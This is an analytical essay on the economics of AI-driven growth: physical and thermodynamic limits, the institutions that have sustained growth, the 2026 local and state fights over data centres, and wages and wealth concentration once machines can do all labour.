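The supply of equipment could grow much faster if machines made it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast, assuming that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can therefore also control robots. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs. He then uses a method devised by von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such a set of industries could reproduce itself.

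Physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half of output, it would double every 20 months. Doubling would take closer to two years in an economy that gave up fossil fuels. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of output and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

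The start would be slower, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. But raising the whole world to the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

None of this requires new inventions, which makes the estimate conservative in one respect. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder also argues that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back. But the estimate depends heavily on complete automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs were automated could move to the remaining tasks. Growth would then end unless machines learned those tasks too.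 He also measures output in tonnes and kilowatt-hours rather than by value, so his doubling times do not contradict the slower growth in economists' weak-link models.

Minerals would probably not stop this expansion early. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so a tenfold rise in its costs would add about 9% to the cost of everything. But a hundredfold rise would nearly double the cost of everything, and the industries in Binder's calculation would eventually use up the easier deposits. Oil would run short first. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives resource estimates equal to 173 years of oil at today's rate of use. If use grew by 30% a year, the same oil would last 15 years.

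### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or trains a language model. The Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. At present this waste heat has almost no effect on the average temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the warming effect of greenhouse gases from human activity.

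The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, 6,000 times the 20 TW that people use. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would reach 120,000 TW in about 380 years. The physicist Thomas Murphy chose this rate because it is close to the historical one and gives a tenfold rise each century. At 30% a year, energy use would reach the same level in 33 years.

Warming would cause trouble well before then. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the surface temperature in kelvin is proportional to the fourth root of the total heat, so 8.6% more heat raises the temperature by about 2%, or 6°C. The table applies their formula to today's energy use.

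| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 84 times | 195 | 17 |
| 6°C, possibly enough for a global collapse of biodiversity | 520 times | 275 | 24 |
| 42°C, at which the Earth could start to lose its oceans | 4,300 times | 370 | 32 |
| 54°C, when waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,000 times | 380 | 33 |

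These dates depend little on the starting power. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, starts from 18 TW, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives 23 TW. Using 23 TW instead of 20 TW brings each date forward by six years at 2.3% growth and by about six months at 30%. The climate model is a larger source of error. It leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed simulations for two industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

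The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Burning coal or fusing hydrogen releases heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar panels use sunlight that mostly would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would have reflected. At best, this cuts the extra heat to about 30% of the energy produced. That reduction would postpone each date in the table by about 53 years at 2.3% growth, but by less than five years at 30%. Even perfect panels covering the whole planet would warm it by about 27°C. Power beamed down from space would not have this advantage, because it would bring in heat from outside.

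If energy use grew in step with output, Binder's industrial expansion would cause 6°C of warming after nine doublings. That would take nine years at his fastest rate, or 18 if each doubling took two years. Continuing to expand at that speed would require moving heavy industry off the planet within a generation or using far less energy per unit of output.

### From the Earth to the Sun's whole output

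Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long constant growth in energy use, starting from today's total, would take to reach a series of limits. The times below follow from their formulas.

| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 300 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
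| Fusion fuel (deuterium) in the oceans runs out | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion would have to be faster than light | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

The deuterium in the seas holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, but the heat from using it would boil the planet long before the fuel ran out. Even using the Sun's entire output, about two billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, would postpone the limit by less than 150 years at 15% annual growth.

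The last column starts the 15% growth too early, because Nachtrieb and Smith take that rate from the recent growth of data centres and apply it to all the energy people use. If only data centres grew at that rate, they would take just over a century to reach the boiling limit instead of 67 years. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could gain from the move into space that the paper recommends. But the main result follows from compound growth and does not depend on anyone's view of AI.

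### How much computing a joule can buy

An economy that can't increase its energy supply could still do more with the energy it has, but there is a known limit to how much computing it could get from that energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, such as 0, regardless of what it held before, so two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics require this reduction to release heat into the surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

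A current AI chip uses very roughly a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation, which is about 350 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips of the present kind could become about 350,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. Tenfold improvements every year would get them there in less than six years. Better software can keep reducing the number of operations a task needs, but each task presumably requires some minimum number.

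There are two possible ways around Landauer's limit. The first is to compute at lower temperatures, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. A computer at a tenth of room temperature could erase ten times as many bits with each joule, but a radiator at that temperature gives off only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre. The computer would therefore need a thousand times the radiator area to erase the same number of bits per second as one at room temperature. The second is reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. In theory it has no minimum energy per step, but real machines make errors, and correcting errors erases bits.

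### Growth at the speed of light

A civilisation that already used the Sun's whole output could grow further only by reaching other stars. If it expanded in all directions at a constant speed, the volume of its territory would be proportional to the cube of time. The volume would then grow by a fraction 3/t a year, where t is the number of years since the expansion began. That is 3% a year after 100 years, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000. Each doubling would take longer than the last, because the volume doubles only when t increases by 26%. The next doubling would take about 78 years at year 300 and about 780 years at year 3,000.

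This growth rate does not depend on the speed of the ships. At a tenth of the speed of light, the territory is a thousand times smaller at every date than it would be at light speed, but it still grows by 1% in year 300. Growth slows further once the territory is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick, because it can then spread in only two dimensions. Ord calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic". He adds that if a galactic superintelligence would be more capable than one limited to a single star, reaching that level would take a very long time.

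In his 2021 essay "This Can't Go On", the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued that even ordinary growth must be temporary. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Even in 10,000 years, a short time compared with the history of the human species, light could cross only about a tenth of the galaxy.

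Karnofsky concluded that the present period of growth is highly unusual and must end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion that uses up the available room sooner. His argument rules out permanent steady growth, but it gives no reason to expect one of these endings over the others. *Exponentials vs the Universe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses instead on the universe's finite capacity for useful work, which it calls the only truly non-renewable resource. Every use of energy consumes some of this capacity, so a society might have to stop growing, and eventually stop altogether, even if it had plenty of matter left.

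### Can value grow without energy?

Economists reply that output measures value, and a better song or medicine need not use more energy than a worse one. If the economy can grow while its use of energy and materials stays fixed, which is called decoupling, physical limits do not have to limit economic growth.

Economic growth has partly decoupled from energy use. According to Murphy, the world economy has grown at about 3% a year and energy use at about 2%, because the energy needed for each dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year. The IEA estimates that the extra growth due to AI would add only 1–4% to the world's energy demand in 2035, because most of that growth would come in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, which use relatively little energy.

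Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, calculate that if energy use stopped rising, productivity gains at the past rate could support economic and population growth totalling only 1.2% a year. Much of that past trend comes from efficiency gains that cannot continue for long. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum efficiency. Murphy adds that some apparent decoupling of economic growth from energy use only reflects industry moving abroad, as a study of Switzerland found.

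Murphy's main argument is about prices. If physical activities make up half of the economy when they stop growing, and the whole economy keeps growing tenfold each century, their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, even though they are essential and their supply is fixed. One person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy thinks the physical share must therefore stop falling at some point, and that growth must stop with it. If the share stops falling at a quarter, the economy can at most double after physical growth ends.

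The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second does not follow. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods in fixed supply and the rest on services that get 2% better each year at the same cost. Statisticians who adjust for quality would record growth of about 1.5% a year, even though the physical share of spending never fell. Growth is therefore possible with a minimum physical share if services of a given quality become cheaper as fast as services improve.

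The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is exactly 1 in the example. If it is below 1, people spend a rising share of their income on the scarce physical goods, and improvements in services can add only a limited amount to output, as was true of thinking when the amount of lifting was fixed. The evidence for low elasticities between tasks therefore supports Murphy's conclusion better than his own argument about shares does. Farming, whose share of rich economies has fallen to a few per cent, is a poor counterexample, because the supply of food has grown enormously.

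Even an elasticity of 1 only postpones the difficulty. After ten thousand years of 2% growth, services would have to be 10⁸⁶ times as good as today's while using no more matter or energy. Perhaps a statistical agency could produce such a number, but it is hard to say what it would mean for anyone's life. Decoupling could plausibly sustain growth for decades or centuries after energy use levels off, but this is a much weaker claim than saying it could do so forever.

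### Overshoot

Growth that meets a limit may not level off smoothly. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of population, food, industry, resources and pollution to explore this. In most runs, growth ended in collapse before 2100, often around the middle of the century. Doubling the estimated resources, recycling aggressively and controlling pollution did not prevent a decline. The team avoided collapse only in runs where they held down industrial output and, from 1975, set birth rates equal to death rates.

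The model's collapses came from delays, because pollution and depletion can take decades to do their full harm and industry grew past what the planet could support before anything slowed it. Critics at the University of Sussex found in 1973 that the results were very sensitive to a few assumptions, which they thought too pessimistic. Others objected that resource use grew exponentially in the model while the technology to relieve shortages improved only in steps, if at all.

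Murphy reports that later comparisons have found no significant departure from the model runs that collapse this century, and have ruled out the report's best case. But most of those collapses are still in the future, and a model can match several decades of growth and still be wrong about what ends it, as many S-curves are.

The point about delays still holds despite these criticisms, and it matters more in a fast-growing economy. If people noticed a limit 20 years after passing it, an economy growing at 2.3% a year would be 58% above the limit, while one growing at 30% a year would be at about 190 times the limit. Better monitoring and forecasting could shorten the delay, but they would have to improve a great deal to keep the overshoot the same in a faster economy.

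### How much room is left

*Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, which adds damage from waste heat to a standard growth model, finds that growth can continue in the long run only if people deal with the heat. A society that stays on Earth would have to keep its energy use below a ceiling, which could be far above present use. Limiting warming from waste heat to 1°C would still allow 84 times today's energy use. If the economy grew 30% a year, however, it would reach that limit in 17 years.

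Computing has much more room to grow. Suppose data centres added 20 TW to the world's energy use, as much as humanity now uses for everything. In Balbi and Lingam's model, that would warm the planet by about 0.01°C. Since 20 TW is about 360 times what data centres use today, they could do more than a hundred million times as much computing with chips 350,000 times as efficient. If chips improved only a thousandfold, they could still do 360,000 times as much.

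Endless acceleration is physically impossible on these figures, and so is constant exponential growth in energy use beyond a few thousand years. A very large rise followed by a plateau is possible, though whether the plateau would be stable is a separate question. Explosive growth could reach the plateau within a few decades, while slow growth would take centuries.

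## The institutions that sustained growth has needed

England industrialised only around 1800, although it had more coal in the ground in 1300, so energy and materials were evidently not enough. Explaining the delay is a large part of the economics of growth, and as Olovsson and Popov (2025) point out in *Understanding sustained growth*, the economics Nobel prize went to work on growth in both 2024 and 2025. If growth is to be an end-state, whatever sustains it has to keep working even when machines do most of what people used to do.

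### Why invention did not lead to growth before 1800

*From stagnation to sustained growth* (Enflo and Hassler, 2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular background to the 2025 prize, compares England and Sweden before and after industrialisation. Between 1300 and 1700 both countries adopted important inventions, such as the printing press, but income per person barely grew. Over the past 200 years it has grown by about 1.5% a year on average, enough to multiply it roughly twentyfold.

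The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 prize, explains the change by distinguishing two kinds of useful knowledge: prescriptive knowledge, which consists of recipes, drawings and instructions for making something work, and propositional knowledge, which explains why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had recipes and philosophers had theories, but neither group learned much from the other. Without a theory, an inventor could not tell a difficult project from an impossible one, so clever people spent years trying to build perpetual-motion machines and turn other metals into gold.

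In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement and on experiments that others could repeat, which made their theories more useful to people who built things. Knowledge of atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine. Steelmaking improved once steelmakers understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Technology also influenced science, as when physicists developed thermodynamics while trying to understand steam engines.

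Mokyr adds that inventions need people who can build them. Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter was never built, whereas eighteenth-century Britain had many artisans and engineers who could turn a design into a product that sold. A society also has to let new products displace old ones, although those who lose out will resist. Mokyr thinks the British Parliament helped because it gave interest groups a place to bargain and gave the privileged fewer chances to block change outright.

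Theory can weaken resistance too. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found in the 1840s that far fewer mothers died in childbirth when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and Enflo and Hassler suggest that doctors might have accepted his advice sooner if he could have shown them the bacteria.

This account of Britain is persuasive, but it covers only one country, and a historian can always find things that the first country to industrialise had and others lacked. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the winners fully deserving but says the committee overstated their achievement, since nobody has yet fully explained growth driven by innovation.

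### The Aghion–Howitt model

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the prize, published a mathematical model of creative destruction in 1992. It shows how an economy can grow steadily while its firms keep failing. In the United States, more than a tenth of companies go out of business each year, and about as many start.

In a simple version of the model, one firm holds the patent on the best available product and earns a profit of π a year. Its rivals pay for research in the hope of inventing something better. If p is the chance per year that one of them succeeds and r is the interest rate, the leading position is worth

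V = π/(r + p)

The risk of losing the market lowers the value of leading it just as a higher interest rate would. If the leader's profit is $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5% and the annual chance of replacement is 15%, the leader's position is worth $50 million. Firms fund research to win that position. When a rival succeeds, the old leader loses its profit, the new leader starts to earn, and other firms start trying to replace it.

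If each innovation improves the product by 10%, a 15% chance of success per year gives average growth of about 1.4%. More research would raise growth, but leaders would also be replaced sooner. At a 45% chance of replacement a year, the leader's position is worth only $20 million. Firms therefore expand research until the value of becoming the leader just covers the cost of the research, and this determines the growth rate. Household savings fund the research. Those savings depend on the interest rate, which depends on growth, so Aghion and Howitt had to solve for all of these together.

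The resulting growth can be slower or faster than is best for society. When a new product replaces an old one, the knowledge in the old product survives because the new one builds on it. If that knowledge adds $10 million a year to the economy permanently, it is worth $200 million to society at a 5% interest rate, four times what the inventor could expect to earn. This gap is an argument for subsidising research. But suppose a newcomer's product is only slightly better, worth an extra $1 million a year to society, and still captures the whole $10 million of yearly profit. Society gains $20 million and the newcomer gains $50 million, mostly at the old leader's expense. In that case, there can be too much research and growth can be too fast.

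The same arithmetic explains why leading firms try to stop the process. If the leader could prevent all future competition, its position would be worth $200 million instead of $50 million. It could therefore spend up to $150 million on lawyers, lobbying and buying rivals, while the next inventor stands to gain only $50 million. The Academy warned in its press release, which Hiru News reprinted, that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage such conflicts constructively.

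In the model, explosive growth would reduce the reward for innovating. To grow at 30% a year through improvements of 10%, an economy needs nearly three innovations a year. A leader would last between four and five months on average, and at the same interest rate its position would be worth less than $4 million. Research would be profitable only if each innovation cost about a fourteenth as much as before, or if the winner served a much larger market. Cheap AI researchers could plausibly reduce the cost that much. If they did not, growth would settle at a lower rate, however good the technology was.

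### What governments have to provide

Sustained growth needs enough competition to threaten leading firms, but not so much that innovation stops being profitable. Research building on the 1992 model found that innovation suffers when a market is too concentrated or not concentrated enough. Enflo and Hassler mention dominant companies as one possible reason growth has slowed in recent decades despite promising technology, and think governments may need stronger policies against them.

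Newcomers also need money and knowledge. A person with a good idea but no savings depends on banks and investors who are free to back a challenger, and a person who lacks the necessary knowledge depends on education. Enflo and Hassler count social mobility among the conditions for growth because, if people can enter an occupation only when their parents belonged to it, many who could have improved it never get the chance.

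High growth also means that more jobs disappear. Enflo and Hassler suggest protecting workers rather than jobs, as in flexicurity, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily and the state supports them and helps them find new work. Anna Dreber Almenberg, a member of the prize committee, made a similar case to the Stockholm School of Economics for insurance or other support. Such support is fairer and gives people less reason to fight the next invention. According to *Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, by the Palestinian research institute MAS, Mokyr holds that Britain overcame resistance to new machines during the Industrial Revolution only by introducing safety nets.

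### Do good institutions cause growth?

Rich countries tend to have honest courts and secure property rights, but they can also better afford them. In a 2001 paper, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, tried to separate cause from effect. They used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 former colonies, assuming that these rates had shaped institutions long ago but did not affect incomes today in any other way.

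They reasoned that where Europeans survived, as in New Zealand, they settled in large numbers and set up institutions that protected their own property. Where most of them died, as in Nigeria, a few built institutions to extract what they could, and later governments inherited those institutions. Settler death rates predicted how safe investors felt from confiscation in the 1980s and 1990s, and the countries with safer property were much richer. The paper estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

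The main criticism concerns the death rates. The economist David Albouy showed in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries had figures borrowed from other countries, sometimes on weak evidence. The data also mixed soldiers on campaign, who die at much higher rates, with soldiers in barracks, in a way that favoured the theory. When he corrected for this, the link between mortality and institutions became too weak to support reliable estimates. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that their result holds when they limit the influence of the most extreme death rates. Edward Glaeser and three co-authors had objected in 2004 that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, and that the method cannot show which of the two made their colonies rich.

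Albouy's criticism seriously weakens the sevenfold estimate, but it does not show that institutions are unimportant, and hardly anyone in the debate thinks they are. China is harder for the theory to explain, because it grew very fast for decades even though its courts do not restrain the ruling party. Acemoglu and Robinson predicted in 2012 that growth of this kind would run out once it depended on creative destruction. China's growth has slowed considerably since then, but Chinese firms now lead the world in batteries and electric cars, so the prediction looks at best half right.

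### The Dutch Golden Age

Growth started several times before 1800 and then stopped. The sociologist Jack Goldstone called these episodes "efflorescences" in a 2002 article. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that they never lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics and natural disasters erased the progress.

One of Goldstone's cases is the Dutch Republic. In the 1580s, merchants and craftsmen fleeing the war with Spain moved north from Antwerp with their money and skills. In the 1590s, a Dutch miller patented a wind-powered sawmill, and shipyards in Hoorn began to build the fluyt, a cheap cargo ship that needed far fewer sailors than its rivals. These ships brought so much grain from the Baltic that many Dutch farmers could switch to dairying, which paid better. Peat supplied cheap heat to brewers, brickmakers and sugar refiners. The East India Company,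 founded in 1602, sold shares that anyone could trade. By the 1650s, the province of Holland could borrow at about 4%, and the Dutch had become the richest people in Europe.

Dutch growth faded after about 1670. England had already shut Dutch ships out of much of its trade, and France had raised its tariffs. In 1672 both countries attacked, and French troops occupied a large part of the Republic. Wars with France continued on and off until 1713 and left Holland spending most of its tax revenue on interest. Dutch savers increasingly lent their money abroad, much of it to the British government. The country stayed rich for another century, but with little further growth.

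So when growth ended, the Republic kept the progress it had made. It remained wealthy but stopped advancing, a modest version of the plateau that might follow an explosion. The case also complicates any list of conditions for sustained growth, because growth ended even though the Republic had secure property, cheap finance, skilled craftsmen, scientists as good as Christiaan Huygens and more tolerance of dissent than most of its neighbours.

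Goldstone thought Britain's growth would have faded in the same way without the steam engine and the unusually wide interest in mechanical science that produced it. This fits Mokyr's emphasis on theory and practice, but it also makes the outcome look rather lucky. Modern growth has lasted little more than twice as long as the Dutch boom, a short time for something people hope is permanent.

### What a machine economy would still need

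Enflo and Hassler note that, on Mokyr's account, AI could strengthen the exchange between theory and practice. It is less clear whether the other conditions would still matter if AI systems did nearly all research and production while people remained owners, voters and customers.

The usual case for property rights is that people will not build or invent if somebody else can take the result. An AI system that does research presumably needs no patent to motivate it, so its owner could assign it to the most useful problem. Private investors would still want assurance that nobody will confiscate a data centre they have paid for. A government could go further and direct all such systems from one office. Soviet planning failed partly because planners lacked information and factory managers had reasons to hide it from them, and AI might solve both problems. But a planner whose power rests on existing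 technology has the same reason as a leading firm to block technology that would replace it. The right of newcomers to compete therefore seems harder to do without than patents.

Courts might have less routine work, because software can hold a payment until a sensor confirms delivery, and two AI agents could agree in advance on how to settle a dispute. These methods suit contracts about things that software can observe, but they work badly when a robot injures someone and the companies involved blame each other. They also offer no protection against whoever controls the software. Mokyr's account and that of Acemoglu and his colleagues both depend on limits to what powerful people can do. An economy with faster machines needs those limits just as much, though its judges may struggle to keep up.

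Openness to criticism is another condition that AI might partly automate. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof even if the result would embarrass a senior professor, and AI systems have no careers to protect, though the companies that own them have interests of their own. Copies of one model also share its biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result is right. Enflo and Hassler list restrictions on academic freedom among the threats to continued growth. Automating research could make such restrictions easier to impose, because a government or company could discourage a line of inquiry by changing only a few widely used models.

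Skilled people would be unnecessary if robots could build, repair and improve everything, including one another. Until then, the missing skills are weak links, and an electrician may matter more to a data centre than another thousand AI programmers. An AI system that correctly predicts which compound will cure a disease, without anyone understanding why, also supplies only prescriptive knowledge of the kind people relied on before 1800. If Mokyr is right, progress based on such recipes could stall, because nobody would know which ones to extend or when they will fail. However, the system may contain something that functions as a theory, even if people cannot read it. Progress stopped before 1800 because nobody had the theory, so a machine that has one might continue without us. People would still have to decide whether to trust it, and they might not, just as many of Semmelweis's colleagues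 rejected handwashing when he could not explain why it worked.

In a democracy, automated growth would still need some public consent, even though automation would weaken the public's power in other ways. Workers could not stop an automated factory by striking, and a government with machines that obeyed it could overrule its citizens more easily, a danger that belongs with the question of who holds power when labour is no longer needed. But machines need land, water and power lines, and the people who live nearby have some say over all of these, which American voters have lately been using.

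### The fight over data centres

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had supported the industry only months earlier, halted new data-centre connections to the state grid on 3 August 2026 (Kearney and Crooks, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*, 2026). He ordered an audit of the projects' power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits and told regulators to make data centres pay for the grid equipment they need (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

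This did not satisfy his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who promised a full moratorium and beat him on 3 November. She is the first Democrat to win the office in more than three decades. CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) lists living costs and schools among the main issues of her campaign, so the result was not simply a vote on data centres.

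Less than two weeks after the election, the state's environmental agency resumed reviewing permits. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that the first approval appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The pause on grid connections continued, with the audit due by 10 December. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes protections for residents.

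New York acted before Texas, in July, when its governor halted new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts for up to a year. This was the first statewide moratorium in the country. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict construction. Legislators in New Mexico heard in July that a moratorium was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (KRWG, 2026) describes a proposed pause that might last 18 months.

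Many refusals have been local. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of those voting opposed data-centre development and that citizens, not officials, had proposed more than half of the measures. Many measures set a cap, often at 25 megawatts, or a pause of some months. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright with more than three-quarters of the vote, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on the facilities that use the most water, unless voters decide otherwise, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

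National polls are consistent with this. Kearney and Crooks cite an exit poll in which 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42% of registered voters called limits on construction very important or their most important issue. In Texas, 79% of likely voters supported a limit on the number of data centres. The exit poll probably overstates opposition to AI itself, because people often object to having an airport or a prison nearby while wanting the country to have some. Most of the complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and better terms could address at least some of them.

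The terms so far have often been poor. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the large data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, but Kern cites another estimate that running it will take about 100 people. The town as a whole has gained something, since its sales-tax revenue was running 34% above the previous year's. But rents have risen by nearly half, and tenants may see no benefit to offset the increase.

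This opposition may slow construction less than the headlines suggest. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 121 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2027–2030, with about 3 of them delayed by a renewed Texas pause lasting until September 2027. Another year of pauses would raise the delayed capacity to more than 10 gigawatts. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on, and ordinary building delays matter more than politics. This is one consultancy's forecast, and it assumes that the pauses end. Rystad expects the stricter financial terms to outlast the pauses. Virginia, for instance, will require data centres to commit to 14-year contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security.

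The law also limits what voters can refuse. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent local ban on data centers for excluding a lawful use of land, which is why most towns choose a temporary halt. Developers can challenge a temporary halt too, for instance by claiming the council lacked the authority or evidence to impose it. Growth has needed both secure property and public consent, and in these cases a court may have to choose between them.

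The restrictions also help some of the companies they target. The National Law Review notes that data centres with permits and power become more valuable when new ones are harder to build, because they face less competition and can charge higher rents. In the Aghion–Howitt model, a leading firm would pay for this protection from competition, which voters have given these companies for free.

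## Income, ownership and political power when labour is no longer needed

Residents can delay a data centre, but most people have much more bargaining power as workers. They get most of their income from work, and firms and governments that depend on that work have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines could do every job as well and more cheaply, people would lose both the income and the bargaining power, unless they owned something else that others needed.

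### Wages when machines can do every job

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is traditional capital, such as buildings and tools, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Employers care only about the sum H + M, so they pay a person no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work.

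Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 workers, output is 100, of which workers as a group get 50 and owners of capital get 50. Machines that do the work of another 100 people raise output to 141, but the wage falls by 29% because there is now twice as much labour for the same amount of traditional capital. Workers together get 35, the owners of the machines get 35, and the owners of traditional capital get 71.

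These high returns lead owners to build more capital. Once there are 200 units of capital, output is 200 and the wage has returned to its original level, but workers get only a quarter of all income. If owners keep adding machines and capital in the same proportion, the economy grows without any new inventions. Workers are no poorer than before, though their share of income approaches zero.

This fairly comfortable outcome requires unlimited supplies of everything that production needs. If capital and labour instead multiply a hundredfold on the same amount of land, with no improvement in technology, wages fall by about a fifth when land receives 5% of income, and by 60% when it receives 20%. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the owners of land, or of anything else in fixed supply, eventually collect all the gains. Workers could lose out even if wages held up, because richer people would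 outbid them for homes near the centre of a city. Wages would also fall if machines kept getting cheaper, since nobody will pay a person $20 an hour for work that a machine does for $5.

Wages may rise before they fall for people who can do the remaining bottleneck tasks that machines cannot yet do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a path, inspired by earlier simulations, on which wages grow for a while and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers' incomes are secure.

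Korinek and Stiglitz think governments could in principle compensate workers at little cost, because much of the gain is a windfall. A tax on land, for example, does not reduce the amount of land. Taxing the windfall on existing capital is harder, since the government has to tell old capital from new to avoid discouraging investment. They also argue that such transfers do not interfere with the market, because if people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody sold such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet. Korinek and Stiglitz do not address the politics of compensation, which may well be harder than the economics.

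### Who would own the machines

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on the concentration of wealth.

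The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, incomes would become as unequal as wealth. They would probably be even more unequal, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which do not help to make robots, and 42% of Americans own no shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for incomes could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

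Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two people each start with $100,000 and earn 20% a year. One saves 90% of the return, so her wealth grows at 18% a year, and the other saves 50%, so his grows at 10%. After 20 years she has about $2.7 million and he has about $670,000, a ratio of four to one. After 40 years the ratio is nearly 17 to one. A third person who started with nothing and could not earn a wage would still have nothing. If the return were only 5%, the same saving rates would make the first person about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years.

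But he spends more than she does for almost 23 years, because he lives on 10% of his wealth each year and she lives on 2% of hers. Between people who both own capital, the growing wealth gap therefore first affects who controls investment, and only later who lives better.

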